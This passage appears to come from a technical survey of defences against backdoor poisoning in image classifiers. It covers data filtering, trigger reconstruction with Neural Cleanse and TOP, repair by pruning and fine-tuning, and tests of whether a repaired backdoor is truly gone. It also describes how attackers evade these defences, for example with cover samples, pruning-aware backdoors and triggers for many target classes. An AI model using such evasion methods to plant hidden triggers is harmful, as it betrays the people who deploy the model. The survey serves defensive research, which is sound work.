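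Just and colleagues' own method does not use gradients. It measures how far each training picture and its label, taken together, lie from the clean ones. In the test with 2,500 relabelled pictures, the worst-ranked fifth of the data contained at least 80% of them. But removing that fifth could discard up to 8,000 good pictures, and the method used 10,000 clean pictures.

### Prototype-Guided Robust Learning

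*Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, first published in September 2025, also compares training pictures with clean ones, but needs only about ten clean pictures per class. The method (PGRL) combines two checks because strong and weak backdoors behave differently. A strong backdoor has a conspicuous trigger and many poisoned pictures. The network learns it quickly, and the poisoned pictures form a separate cluster in the network's features. An attacker can weaken the backdoor by adding "cover samples", pictures that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. The network then learns the ordinary task first, and the poisoned pictures blend in with the rest.

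PGRL first trains the network for five rounds on the clean pictures alone, then trains it on the suspect data while applying both checks.

The label check averages the features of the clean pictures in each class to get a prototype. It assigns every training picture to the class with the most similar prototype, and trains on the picture only if that class matches its label. If a picture of a cat with a white square is labelled "truck" but its features are still closest to the cat prototype, PGRL leaves it out. Early in training, a poor network may place every picture near the same prototype, so PGRL also pushes the assignments to spread evenly over the classes, using a technique called optimal transport. Without this step, accuracy in one test fell from 92% to 16% and the ASR rose from 1% to 99%.

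The distance check compares each training picture's features with those of the nearest clean picture that has the same label. From this it computes a closeness score q, and from q a weight:

w = 1 if q > τ, and otherwise w = 2(q − q_min)/(τ − q_min) − 1,

where q_min is the lowest score in the dataset. The researchers set the threshold τ so that 90% of pictures get full weight. The weights of the rest run from 1 down to −1, and a negative weight makes the network unlearn the picture. Ren and colleagues ruled out negative weights because they tend to make training unstable. PGRL limits the danger by setting a negative weight to zero once the network no longer gives the picture its label. Still, the formula always finds somebody to blame: even in a dataset with no poison, a tenth of the pictures would get less than full weight, and the most distant one would start at −1.

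Neither check is enough by itself. On CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data poisoned, the label check caught 98% of the poisoned pictures in an attack with cover samples but only 1% in an attack with a plain patch. The distance check caught 98% of the patched pictures. It also did well against cover samples at 5% poisoning, but it caught only 7% of the poisoned pictures when the attacker poisoned 0.3% of the data.

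Together they worked against three kinds of attack, one of them clean-label, on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The attack success rate was below 2% and accuracy was above 90% in every case, while each of eight other defences failed badly at least once. Training took 4.4 hours instead of 3.8.

PGRL wrongly flagged 2% to 3% of the good pictures on CIFAR-10 and 2% to 5% on ImageNette. When the attacker poisoned only 0.3% of CIFAR-10, or 150 pictures, in the patch attack, PGRL found practically all of them but also flagged about 1,500 good ones. Using one clean picture per class instead of ten raised the share of good pictures flagged from 2% to 7% and lowered accuracy from 92% to 87%, although the ASR stayed at 1%.

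The researchers tested four more attacks, including an ultrasonic trigger in speech recordings, and the attack success rate was at most 2%. All of these were existing attacks. The paper announces an adaptive attack on PGRL but reports no results for it.

### SAGE and the value of a known poison

A defender who inspects data closely enough to certify some examples as clean may also find a few that are poisoned. Other defences discard these, but *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, October 2026) keeps them for comparison. On CIFAR-10, its "verified set" has 22 images: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two known to be poisoned.

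Twenty-two pictures are too few to train a classifier on, so SAGE doesn't adjust any parameters to fit them. It gets its features from a network trained beforehand on CIFAR-100. In that training, the network had to label some pictures by their similarity to others, which taught it to give pictures of the same class similar features. SAGE then estimates the probability that a suspect picture x is poisoned as

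p(x) = Σ_{j poisoned} exp(τ·s(x, j)) / Σ_{all j} exp(τ·s(x, j)),

where s(x, j) is the cosine similarity between the features of x and those of verified picture j. The scale τ, which has nothing to do with PGRL's threshold, controls how much the closest matches dominate. SAGE removes x if p(x) is at least 0.5.

If x were equally similar to all 22 pictures, p would be 2/22, or 0.09. Now suppose x has similarity a to both poisoned pictures and b to all 20 clean ones. SAGE removes x if 2·exp(τa) ≥ 20·exp(τb). With τ at 13, close to a value the paper reports, a must exceed b by at least about 0.18. In practice, the clean pictures from the same class as x probably matter most, since they resemble x more than the other clean pictures do.

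This may be why SAGE needs clean pictures from every class. In one comparison, it discarded about 180 to 220 good pictures when the verified set represented all classes equally, and 1,500 to 2,200 when the clean pictures were drawn at random regardless of class. If the verified set contains two poisoned frogs but no clean ones, an ordinary frog will look suspicious.

Han and colleagues first tested clean-label attacks that have no trigger and aim to make the model misclassify one chosen picture. With 500 poisoned pictures in CIFAR-10, SAGE found at least 480 on average, and the attacks succeeded in at most 5% of trials. It also discarded about 270 to 510 good pictures, or 0.5% to 1% of them. EPIC, a defence that drops examples whose gradients are isolated from the rest, matched SAGE's 5% attack success rate in one of these tests but discarded about 20,000 pictures.

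Accuracy fell by 0.3 to 5.1 percentage points after cleaning. The largest drops were in networks trained from scratch. The loss of training data can hardly be the main cause, because another defence that discarded only about 200 pictures reduced accuracy by about as much in the same tests.

The results against backdoors were weaker. SAGE reduced the ASR of four clean-label backdoors from around 90% or more to between 13% and 46%, while accuracy stayed near 93% or above. The only defence with a lower ASR on three of the four attacks left the model about 50% accurate, so Han and colleagues reasonably consider SAGE the better trade-off. But a trigger that works on 46% of pictures is still a working backdoor, and the paper does not report how many good pictures were lost in these tests.

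SAGE discards less good data than PGRL, but it starts with more information. PGRL's clean pictures show only what normal data looks like, so it treats anything unusual as suspect. SAGE has a known poison, which shows what kind of anomaly to look for. The other defences are so puzzling because their trusted examples contain no trace of the attack, and SAGE does not have this restriction.

Somebody has to find a poisoned picture first. With 1% of the data poisoned, an expert who never made a mistake would need to inspect about 200 randomly chosen pictures to find two. Real inspectors would have to look at far more, since people are poor at spotting clean-label poisons. Counting only the 22 pictures therefore understates the work, unless someone already has a poisoned example from an earlier incident. The defender also has to trust the separate dataset used to train the feature network, in this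 case 50,000 labelled pictures.

Mistakes in a verified set this small could matter a great deal, since a single poisoned frog certified as clean would be half of the clean frogs. Han and colleagues did not test this or any adaptive attacks, though they describe several such attacks. An attacker who doesn't know which pictures the defender will verify can't easily avoid them, but he could make his poisoned pictures less alike so that two known poisons would help little in finding the other 498. Each poisoned picture would then do less damage.

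## Reconstructing a hidden trigger from clean images

Filtering and weighting need access to the training data. Someone who downloads a finished model, or pays another firm to train one, usually has only the model and some clean examples to test it on. Wang and colleagues designed *Neural Cleanse* (2019) for this situation. It uses the clean images to search the model for a trigger, an approach called trigger inversion.

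### A shortcut into one class

Making a model classify a picture of a cat as a truck normally takes a large change to the picture. In the backdoored model from the truck example, a white square of three by three pixels is enough, whatever the picture shows. The smallest change that makes the model classify pictures of every other class as trucks is therefore at most as large as the square. Making it classify them all as cats still takes a large change, because the attacker planted no trigger for that class.

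The defender knows neither the trigger nor the target class, so Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger for each class in turn. A candidate trigger has two parts. The pattern Δ gives a colour for every pixel, and the mask m gives every pixel a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the pattern replaces the original colour. Stamping the trigger on an image x changes pixel i to

x′ᵢ = (1 − mᵢ)xᵢ + mᵢΔᵢ.

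For each class t, the method looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

(average of L(f(x′), t) over the clean images) + λ Σᵢ mᵢ.

The loss L is small when the model assigns the stamped images to class t. The sum of the mask values is roughly the number of pixels that the trigger covers, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises size. Without this penalty, the search could paste a picture of a truck over every image. The method adjusts λ during the search so that the final trigger still moves more than 99% of the clean images into class t. The search uses gradients, as training does, but changes only the mask and the pattern.

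### The median-absolute-deviation test

The search produces one mask per class, and the defender has to decide whether the smallest is suspiciously small. Suppose the mask for "truck" has size 8 and the other nine have sizes 60, 64, 68, 70, 72, 75, 78, 82 and 88.

1. The median of the ten sizes is 71, halfway between 70 and 72.
2. The distances from the median, starting with "truck", are 63, 11, 7, 3, 1, 1, 4, 7, 11 and 17. Their median is 7. This is the median absolute deviation, or MAD.
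3. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 gives 10.4. For normally distributed sizes, this estimates the standard deviation.
4. Dividing each distance by 10.4 gives the class's anomaly index, which is 6.1 for "truck".

Neural Cleanse flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. Here it flags only "truck", since the next smallest mask has an index of 1.1. An ordinary mean and standard deviation would make "truck" stand out less, because its tiny mask would lower the mean and increase the standard deviation. It would be less than three standard deviations below the mean.

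The cut-off in this example is a mask size of about 50. If an honest model's "truck" class happened to be easy to imitate, with a mask of 48, the test would raise a false alarm. Wang and colleagues say that a value with an index above 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier. That figure applies to a single class, but the test examines all ten. If the sizes followed a normal distribution, at least one class would fall below the cut-off in about a fifth of honest models. Xiang and colleagues found a similar rate in practice, when Neural Cleanse flagged 4 of 25 honest models trained on CIFAR-10. They also point out that with ten classes, the defender has only nine ordinary values to compare with the most extreme one.

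### Detection and repair in the original tests

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models. They trained four themselves, one each on digits, traffic signs and two collections of faces. The trigger in these four was a white square covering about 1% of the image. The other two were face-recognition models from an earlier attack, with triggers covering 7% of the image. The highest anomaly index was above 3 in every backdoored model and below 2 in every clean one.

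The search in these tests used the training images, which a customer would rarely have, so the researchers repeated the tests with half of the held-out test images. They could still tell all the models apart. For one model, that half was only 325 photographs of 65 people.

On a model that recognises 1,283 people, the full search took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor. Stopping early for classes that looked harmless cut this to 1.3 hours. The full search found the right target but also flagged 23 other people.

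In the four models with a white square, the recovered trigger appeared in the same place as the original and was somewhat smaller. In the other two, it appeared elsewhere in the image and was less than a fifth of the original's size. It still activated the backdoor, so the search does not necessarily find the attacker's own trigger.

The defender can repair the model by stamping the recovered trigger on clean images, keeping their correct labels, and training the model a little further on them. An image of a cat stamped with a white square keeps the label "cat", so the model learns to ignore the square. Wang and colleagues generally took a tenth of the original training data, without the poisoned images, and stamped the trigger on a fifth of that sample. They trained each model for one pass over the sample.

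The table shows the results in percent. The attack success rate (ASR) is for the attacker's original trigger.

| Model | ASR before | ASR after repair | ASR after training on clean images only | Accuracy before | Accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.9 | 0.6 | 93.4 | 98.5 | 97.7 |
| Traffic signs | 97.4 | 0.1 | 95.7 | 96.5 | 92.9 |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 97.2 | 6.7 | 95.1 | 97.5 | 97.9 |
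| Faces, 65 people | 97.0 | 6.1 | 93.3 | 95.7 | 97.4 |
| Earlier attack, square | 99.9 | 3.7 | 10.9 | 70.8 | 79.2 |
| Earlier attack, watermark | 97.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 71.4 | 78.8 |

The same amount of training on clean images alone left the first four backdoors almost intact, presumably because nothing in those images contradicted the link between the square and the target class. The two models from the earlier attack were easier to repair. Wang and colleagues think this is because that attack relies on a few specific neurons (the units that make up a network), which ordinary training soon disturbs.

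They also tried switching off the neurons that the recovered trigger activated most. On one of the models from the earlier attack, this cut the recovered trigger's success rate to 10%, but the original trigger still worked on 87% of images. A defender, who can test only the recovered trigger, would have thought the repair had largely succeeded.

The repair also uses more clean data than the search needs. For traffic signs, it uses a tenth of the training set, about 3,500 images, which is more than many defenders have.

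### What the clean images contribute

The information about the trigger is in the model's parameters, and the clean images give the search something to try candidate triggers on.

The clean images also rule out false positives. Even in a model without a backdoor, a tiny change can make the model misclassify one picture, but the same change usually doesn't work on other pictures. A small change that moves hundreds of different pictures into the same class is much stronger evidence of a backdoor. With only two or three pictures, the search might find a small mask for every class, and the one for "truck" would no longer stand out.

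The search seems to need few images, provided they are clean. Using a similar search, Xiang and colleagues detected more than 80% of one group of backdoored models with ten clean images per class, and their results levelled off above about 25 per class. The images may not have to come from the model's own task. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) searches adapted versions of the image model CLIP with about 1,000 unlabelled pictures from outside the task. Text is harder to search this way because a program can't adjust a word gradually, as it can a pixel.

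### Backdoors that the search misses

Neural Cleanse works best when the trigger covers few pixels, looks the same in every image and makes the model classify images from all other classes as a single target class. An attacker can avoid detection by breaking any of these conditions.

In the example with ten masks, a square of eight by eight pixels covers 64 pixels, so a recovered mask of the same size would be above the cut-off of 50. In Wang and colleagues' tests on traffic signs, the anomaly index fell below 2 once the square covered more than about a fifth of the image. In the model with 1,283 people, they could detect triggers that covered up to 39% of the image, because the masks for honest classes tend to be larger when there are more classes.

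People would probably notice a square that large but may not notice a faint pattern spread over the whole image. The mask penalty is based on how much of the image a trigger covers, so it steers the search away from these patterns. *Checkerboard* (2026) reports anomaly indices of about 1 for one such pattern.

Other triggers, such as photo filters, change each image differently. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, point out that earlier methods look for a fixed pattern in the pixels and so miss these triggers. Their own method searches the network's features instead.

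The outlier test fails when a model has backdoors for many target classes. If an attacker plants separate triggers for five of the ten classes, the masks might have sizes 8, 8, 9, 9, 10, 72, 75, 78, 82 and 88. The median is then 41 and the MAD is 33, so even the smallest mask has an index of only 0.7. On traffic signs, detection became unreliable when more than 8 of the 43 classes were targets. The search still recovered the right triggers. When all 43 classes were targets, repairing the model with all the recovered triggers cut the average ASR to 2.8%. A cautious defender could therefore skip the outlier test and repair every class. But this would not help if a single trigger moved each class into the next, because no small change would then move all images into the same class.

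An attacker can also make the trigger work on only one class, so that the white square makes the model label ships as trucks but has no effect on cats. Xiang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, with 25 models for each of two faint triggers. Neural Cleanse, with its usual settings, detected 9 of the 25 models with one trigger and 4 of the 25 with the other. It detected all 25 models in a third group, whose trigger worked on every class except the target.

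Their own method searches each pair of classes separately. It detected 23 of the 25 backdoored models for each of the two single-class triggers and flagged none of the 25 honest models. Ten classes form 90 ordered pairs, so the outlier test also has more values to compare. Searching all the pairs was slightly faster than Neural Cleanse, because it is easier to move one class than nine. However, they designed the method for faint triggers, not visible ones such as a pair of glasses.

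Veldanda and Garg (2020), in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, tried a wider range of attacks on nine models. They counted a defence as successful if it brought the ASR below 20%. Neural Cleanse succeeded unaided on one model, whose trigger was a Post-it note on a traffic sign, and on two more when given the target class. Veldanda and Garg argue that defences designed around one kind of backdoor tend to exploit its peculiarities and then fail on other kinds.

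A malicious training provider can also make an ordinary trigger harder to detect by training less strongly on the poisoned data. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) found that this lowers the anomaly index. In one setting, half of the backdoored models fell below the threshold of 2. The paper aimed to detect any backdoor that works more often than chance, so some of the undetected models may have been less useful to an attacker.

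### TOP and changes that transfer between images

Huster and Ekwedike's method, TOP, detects backdoors without comparing classes with one another. For each validation image, it finds a small change that makes the model misclassify the image (it doesn't matter as which class), then adds that change to all the other validation images. In a clean model, most of these changes don't transfer well, but in a backdoored model, the change is often close to the trigger and so works on many images.

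TOP measures this in two ways. With n images and a change δⱼ found for image j, there are n² combinations of an image and a change. The fool rate is the share of combinations in which the model's prediction changes:

fool rate = (1/n²) × (number of pairs i, j with f(xᵢ + δⱼ) ≠ f(xᵢ)).

The fool concentration is the share of the n² combinations in which the prediction changes to the most common new class. With 10 images there are 100 combinations. If 40 predictions change, 30 of them to "truck", the fool rate is 0.4 and the fool concentration is 0.3.

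On small pictures of clothing, two networks without backdoors had a fool rate of 0.08 and a fool concentration of at most 0.03. Eight backdoored networks had fool rates of at least 0.30 and fool concentrations of at least 0.15. In four of the backdoored networks, the trigger's effect on a pixel depended on the pixel's original value, so TOP can detect at least some triggers that vary from image to image.

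Huster and Ekwedike also tested TOP on models from TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoor detection. They report the AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. TOP scored 0.87, 0.85 and 0.83 in three rounds of the programme, using at most 20 validation images per class in the last two. These results are useful, but a defender relying on TOP would still make many mistakes.

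TOP also needs example models to learn which scores are suspicious. One clean and one backdoored model were enough for an AUC above 0.8, but the AUC fell to around 0.75 when the examples came from a different round. Neural Cleanse doesn't need example models because it compares a model's classes with one another. A defender with only a validation set and one suspect model could therefore run Neural Cleanse but would not know what threshold to use for TOP.

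### Suppressing a class's own features

Several later methods look for a wider range of triggers. *UNICORN* (2023) offers a unified framework for trigger inversion, but it still searches every class and needs a small set of correctly labelled clean images. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, describes DeBackdoor, which tries many kinds of trigger, such as patches and blended patterns, without access to the model's parameters. DeBackdoor needs a clean dataset less than 1% the size of the training set and was almost always right in its own tests, though it too missed the pattern in *Checkerboard*.

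*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) addresses weak backdoors and false alarms. If "truck" is the backdoor's target class, a search can get images classified as trucks either by making them look more like trucks or by using the trigger. For a class without a backdoor, only the first method is available. If the search is prevented from making images look like the class it is testing, classes without a backdoor should become much harder to reach, while the target class should remain easy to reach.

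The paper first explains this with a simpler detector, which compares each class's highest possible score. Suppose a model has three features, one each for looking like a cat, looking like a truck and containing the white square. Its "cat" score is 5 times the cat feature, and its "truck" score is 3 times the truck feature plus 2 times the square feature. If the features form a vector of length 1, the highest possible "cat" score is 5 and the highest "truck" score is √13, or about 3.6, so "cat" looks more suspicious. If the detector can't use a class's own feature, the highest "cat" score is 0 and the highest "truck" score is 2, so "truck" looks more suspicious.

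A real network's features aren't labelled, so the method uses a few clean images of each class to find the features the network needs to recognise that class. When it searches for a "truck" trigger, it penalises stamped images that resemble clean trucks in those features. The version based on Neural Cleanse adds this penalty to the usual loss and mask size. Neural Cleanse tests a trigger for "truck" on images of the other classes, and this version also uses clean trucks to identify the features the stamped images should not reproduce.

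*BAN* (2024) found a flaw in an earlier detector that separates features in a similar way. That detector had no limit on how many features it could classify as ordinary, so it could include all of them, even the backdoor's. The same mistake would probably do less harm here, because the method takes the features to avoid from clean trucks, which don't contain the trigger.

Yang, Miller and Kesidis report that their penalty improved several detectors on three image datasets and gave promising results against an attack designed to defeat it. But the version based on Neural Cleanse still represents the trigger as one mask and one pattern, so photo filters used as triggers are likely to remain a problem. It also still relies on finding an outlier among the classes, which an attacker could hide by targeting many classes.

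## Repairing a backdoored model with a few clean examples

A defender who can't reconstruct the trigger can still try to repair the model. The simplest repair is fine-tuning, which here means training the model a little further on the defender's clean examples. Fine-tuning did little to remove the backdoor from most of the models that Wang and colleagues used to test Neural Cleanse. Stronger methods use the clean examples to decide which parts of the network to remove, or change the fine-tuning so that the parameters move further from where the attacker left them.

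### Removing neurons that clean data doesn't use

A neuron's activation is the number it outputs for a particular input. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, found that some neurons in backdoored networks responded to the trigger but were almost inactive on ordinary inputs. Clean examples can't reveal what such a neuron is for, but they do show that the ordinary task hardly depends on it. The method works as follows:

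1. Run the validation examples through the network and record each neuron's average activation.
2. Remove, or "prune", the least active neuron, then the next, and so on, checking validation accuracy each time.
3. Stop when accuracy has fallen by a set amount.
4. Fine-tune what is left on clean examples.

The researchers tried this on three backdoored models. The first recognised faces, and identified anyone wearing a certain pair of sunglasses as one particular person. The second recognised spoken digits, and reported the next digit up when the recording contained a particular noise. The third misread traffic signs that had a Post-it note on them. In each model, they pruned a single late layer. The backdoor stopped working once they had removed between 68% and 82% of that layer's neurons, while accuracy on clean inputs stayed close to its original level. A defender doesn't have the trigger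 to test the backdoor with, so she has to use accuracy to decide when to stop pruning. When the researchers stopped after a four-point drop in accuracy, the attack success rate had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

An attacker who expects pruning can prune the network before adding the backdoor. He trains it on clean data, removes the inactive neurons and trains the smaller network on poisoned data, which forces the backdoor to share neurons with the ordinary task. He then puts the removed neurons back, adjusted so that they stay inactive. The defender's pruning removes these inactive neurons and leaves the backdoor in place. On the face model, pruning disabled this backdoor only after accuracy on clean faces had dropped below 23%.

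Fine-tuning alone has the opposite weakness. It changes only the neurons that clean examples activate, so in an ordinary attack it leaves the backdoor neurons mostly unchanged. But if the backdoor shares neurons with the model's normal task, fine-tuning changes those neurons too. Combining pruning with fine-tuning therefore covers both cases. The table shows the ASR in percent. For traffic signs, where any wrong answer counted as a success, it shows the share of the model's accuracy lost when the Post-it note was present.

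| Model | Attacker | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Ordinary | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Faces | Expects pruning | 99.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Speech | Ordinary | 77.0 | 43.5 | 2.0 |
| Speech | Expects pruning | 78.0 | 52.0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 99.1 | 92.1 | 28.8 |
| Traffic signs | Expects pruning | 89.9 | 41.9 | 36.6 |

Fine-pruning never reduced clean accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points. These results were impressive in 2018, but the method did worse against some other attacks. When Wu and Wang tested it in 2021 against the Blended attack, which mixes a faint pattern into the whole picture, the attack still succeeded 65% of the time.

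### Neurons that are easy to disturb

In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) choose which neurons to remove by altering the network and observing its errors. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds a constant called a bias. Their method (ANP) slightly raises or lowers these numbers in whatever combination most increases the loss on clean images. Under changes of the same size, the backdoored networks misclassified more images than a network without a backdoor. They also put most of the misclassified images in the target class, even though none contained the trigger.

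Suppose a neuron detects the white square from the truck example. On an ordinary picture, its weighted inputs add up to 1.0 and its bias is −1.2. The total is negative, so a neuron of the usual kind outputs zero. If the weights grow by 40% and the bias shrinks by 40%, the total becomes 1.4 − 0.72 = 0.68. The neuron now responds to a picture with no square in it and pushes the network towards "truck".

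ANP gives each neuron a mask between 0 and 1 that scales its weights. Let L be the average loss on the clean images, w and b the network's weights and biases, and m the masks. The method looks for the masks that minimise

α L(m·w, b) + (1 − α) max L((m + δ)·w, (1 + ξ)·b).

Here δ and ξ contain one disturbance per neuron, for the weights and biases respectively, and the maximum is over all disturbances no larger than ε. Both terms use the loss on the clean images. The first keeps the network accurate on them. The second is low only if the network stays accurate when disturbed, so minimising it pushes the masks of sensitive neurons towards zero. The method then removes every neuron whose mask is below 0.2 and leaves the others unchanged. When Wu and Wang dropped the second term, no mask came close to zero and the ASR stayed high.

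With 500 clean images from CIFAR-10, Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) reduced the success rate of five attacks from above 90% to below 1%, and that of a sixth, a clean-label attack, to 4%. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points on average. Plain fine-tuning with a large step size removed the backdoors almost as well but lowered accuracy by seven points. ANP works with so few images partly because it adjusts only 4,810 masks rather than the network's 11 million parameters.

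When the limit on the disturbance was large, however, Wu and Wang found that searching harder for the worst disturbance weakened the defence, because too many neurons began to look suspicious. Taking ten search steps instead of one raised the ASR of the Blended attack from 0.5% to 31%. Clean accuracy rose slightly, so a defender would not notice the problem. Wu and Wang suggest tuning the settings on a known attack, and report that the same settings worked on other attacks. But Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024) warn in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* that a fixed pruning threshold may suit only some datasets or attacks.

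### Training against one change to every picture

The defender can also disturb the pictures instead of the neurons. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, look for a single change δ that makes the model misclassify as many clean pictures as possible when added to all of them, and train the model to resist it. Their method (I-BAU) solves

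min over θ of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ C of (1/n) Σᵢ L(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ),

where the n pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) are the clean pictures and their correct labels, and C limits the size of the change. The clean pictures test each candidate change, as in Neural Cleanse, and their labels then tell the model what it should have answered.

I-BAU looks for any change, shared across inputs, that makes the model give wrong answers. Unlike Neural Cleanse, it doesn't search for a target class, so it can handle a trigger that makes the model label each class as the next one. On CIFAR-10, I-BAU cut the ASR of such an attack from 85% to 10%, though accuracy fell from 86% to 80%. Neural Cleanse left the ASR at 83%.

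An obvious way to solve the problem is to alternate between finding the worst change and training against it. The researchers tried this 20 times and got erratic results. One difficulty is that the search finds only an approximately worst change, which itself depends on the model's current parameters. If H(δ, θ) is the average loss above, the gradient that takes this dependence into account is

∂H/∂θ + (∂δ/∂θ)ᵀ ∂H/∂δ.

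The first term treats the change to the pictures as fixed. The second accounts for the slightly different change the search would find once the parameters moved. I-BAU estimates both, and its results were much steadier.

With 5,000 clean pictures, I-BAU reduced the ASR of seven single-target attacks on CIFAR-10 from 98% or more to between 3% and 18%, and lowered accuracy by one to three points. The researchers count anything near 10% as a success, because a model guessing at random among ten classes would choose the target that often. The repair took about seven seconds, compared with more than six minutes for Neural Cleanse. With only 100 clean pictures, I-BAU reduced the ASR of one attack to 4%, but accuracy fell from 85% to 77%.

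In the formula, the trigger adds the same pattern to every picture. Zeng and colleagues also report success in case studies against triggers that don't work this way, such as one that slightly warps the picture. Their theory covers only triggers of limited size. For simple linear models, they prove that resistance learned on n clean pictures carries over to new pictures, with an error term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

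### Sharpness-aware fine-tuning

*Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) argues that plain fine-tuning often fails because a backdoored model usually classifies clean images well already. The loss on these images is low from the start, so the gradients are small and the weights hardly move. In one test, fine-tuning a model for 100 passes over 2,500 clean images reduced the success rate of the Blended attack only from 98% to 82%.

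FT-SAM retrains the network on clean images while disturbing its weights. For each batch, it finds a small change to the weights that raises the loss on those images, calculates the gradient at the changed weights, and applies that gradient to the original ones. This favours weights around which the loss stays low in every direction over weights where a small change causes many errors. The method allows larger changes to larger weights because neurons with large weights tended to be the ones involved in the backdoor. ANP uses a similar disturbance to choose which neurons to delete, whereas FT-SAM keeps and retrains them all.

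FT-SAM reduced the ASR in the Blended test to 5%. Over ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the average ASR was 96% before repair, 39% after plain fine-tuning and 2.5% after FT-SAM. To explain this, Karim and colleagues point to their finding that the loss rises more steeply around a backdoored model's parameters than around a clean model's, which they attribute to the backdoored model having had to learn two tasks at once. They also criticise FT-SAM as slow and say it reduces clean accuracy. It does need two passes through the network per step, but its average accuracy in Zhu and colleagues' ten tests was 92.1%, slightly higher than after plain fine-tuning, so any loss of accuracy must depend on the setting.

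### When the attacker poisoned very few pictures

Fine-tuning works surprisingly well if the attacker poisoned a lot of data. In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) found that when 10% or more of the training pictures were poisoned, retraining just the last layer brought the attack success rate (ASR) below 5%. When only 1% were poisoned, even fine-tuning the whole network reduced the ASR of a simple patch attack only from 100% to 99.8%.

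The researchers attribute this to the features the last layer receives. When many pictures are poisoned, the network learns separate features for them, and a new last layer can treat them differently from clean pictures. When few are poisoned, their features are mixed with those of genuine pictures of the target class, so a repair has to change the earlier layers too.

Their method, Feature Shift Tuning (FST), replaces the last layer with random weights and trains the whole network on the clean pictures. It minimises

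L + α (w · w₀), with the length of w fixed at the length of w₀,

where L is the usual loss, w contains the last layer's new weights and w₀ its old ones. The added term is large when the new weights resemble the old ones, so training pushes them apart.

A small example shows how the two parts work together. Suppose the old "truck" score was 3 times a feature for looking like a truck plus 2 times a feature for the white square, so w₀ is (3, 2). Weights of (3, −2) have the same length and give every clean picture the same score, because clean pictures contain no square. But they lower the dot product with w₀ from 13 to 5. Training on clean pictures keeps the truck weight from changing much but doesn't constrain the square's weight. This example leaves out the changes that the real method also makes to the features themselves.

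In later tests by the same group, with 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, FST reduced the success rates of four attacks to below 1% and kept accuracy at about 94%.

*Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (A, Samavedam and colleagues, 2025) works directly on the features. Like PGRL, it uses the clean pictures to compute a prototype for each class. The paper's measurements suggest that a trigger moves a picture's features roughly along the line from its own class's prototype to the target class's. During fine-tuning, the method therefore penalises clean pictures whose features are displaced from their own prototype towards the target's. Suppose the cat prototype is at (0, 0) and the prototype for truck, the target class, is at (4, 0). For a cat picture at (1, 1), the penalty is the cosine of the angle between (1, 1) and (4, 0), or 0.71. A cat picture at (0, 1) would have no penalty.

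The basic version requires the defender to know the target class, which the researchers suggest finding with Neural Cleanse. They also describe a version without this requirement. They tested the method on everyday objects as triggers, including sunglasses, tattoos and masks on celebrities' faces, and call it the first successful defence against such triggers. Liu and colleagues had removed a sunglasses backdoor in 2018, but its trigger was one particular pair pasted onto every face.

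The method had the best average score across four datasets. The score is the mean of the share of accuracy kept and the share of the attack success rate (ASR) removed, which is a rather lenient measure. A repair that kept all the accuracy and cut the ASR from 100% to 20% would score 0.9 out of 1, although the trigger would still work on one in five images.

### Whether the backdoor is gone

A low ASR after repair shows that the trigger no longer works, but the model may still retain some of what it learned about the trigger. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested for this by briefly training repaired models further on data that included a few poisoned pictures. If a repaired model relearned the backdoor much faster than a clean model learned it from scratch, some trace must have survived the repair.

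For CIFAR-10, the researchers fine-tuned each repaired model for five epochs on 1,000 images. Depending on the attack, between one and ten of these had the trigger and the attacker's label, and the rest were clean. The researchers kept the number of triggered images low because ten images with the simple patch would have taught the backdoor even to a model that had never been poisoned.

For comparison, they included a model that had never been backdoored and one that they had repaired with the attacker's real trigger. To repair it, they put the trigger on some of the clean pictures and trained the model on these with their correct labels. A defender couldn't normally do this, but it shows what a thorough repair looks like. They also tested BTI-DBF, which reconstructs a trigger and then trains the model to ignore it. The table gives averages in percent over four attacks that each poisoned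 5% of the data.

| Model | Accuracy after repair | ASR after repair | ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 95.1 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| Repaired with the real trigger | 93.5 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| ANP | 93.7 | 1.5 | 83.9 |
| I-BAU | 93.1 | 2.9 | 98.3 |
| FT-SAM | 93.1 | 3.0 | 87.3 |
| FST | 94.0 | 0.7 | 93.9 |
| BTI-DBF | 92.6 | 1.5 | 92.1 |

Before retuning, accuracy and ASR do not show which repair is thorough. FST even has higher accuracy and a lower ASR than the thorough repair.

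Across all the main settings, including other networks and datasets, Min and colleagues report an average "recovery" of about 82% ASR for ANP and 85% for FST. They don't define "recovery", but the figures match the average ASR after retuning. The average rise in ASR was slightly smaller, about 80 points for ANP and 84 for FST, a difference that hardly affects the conclusion.

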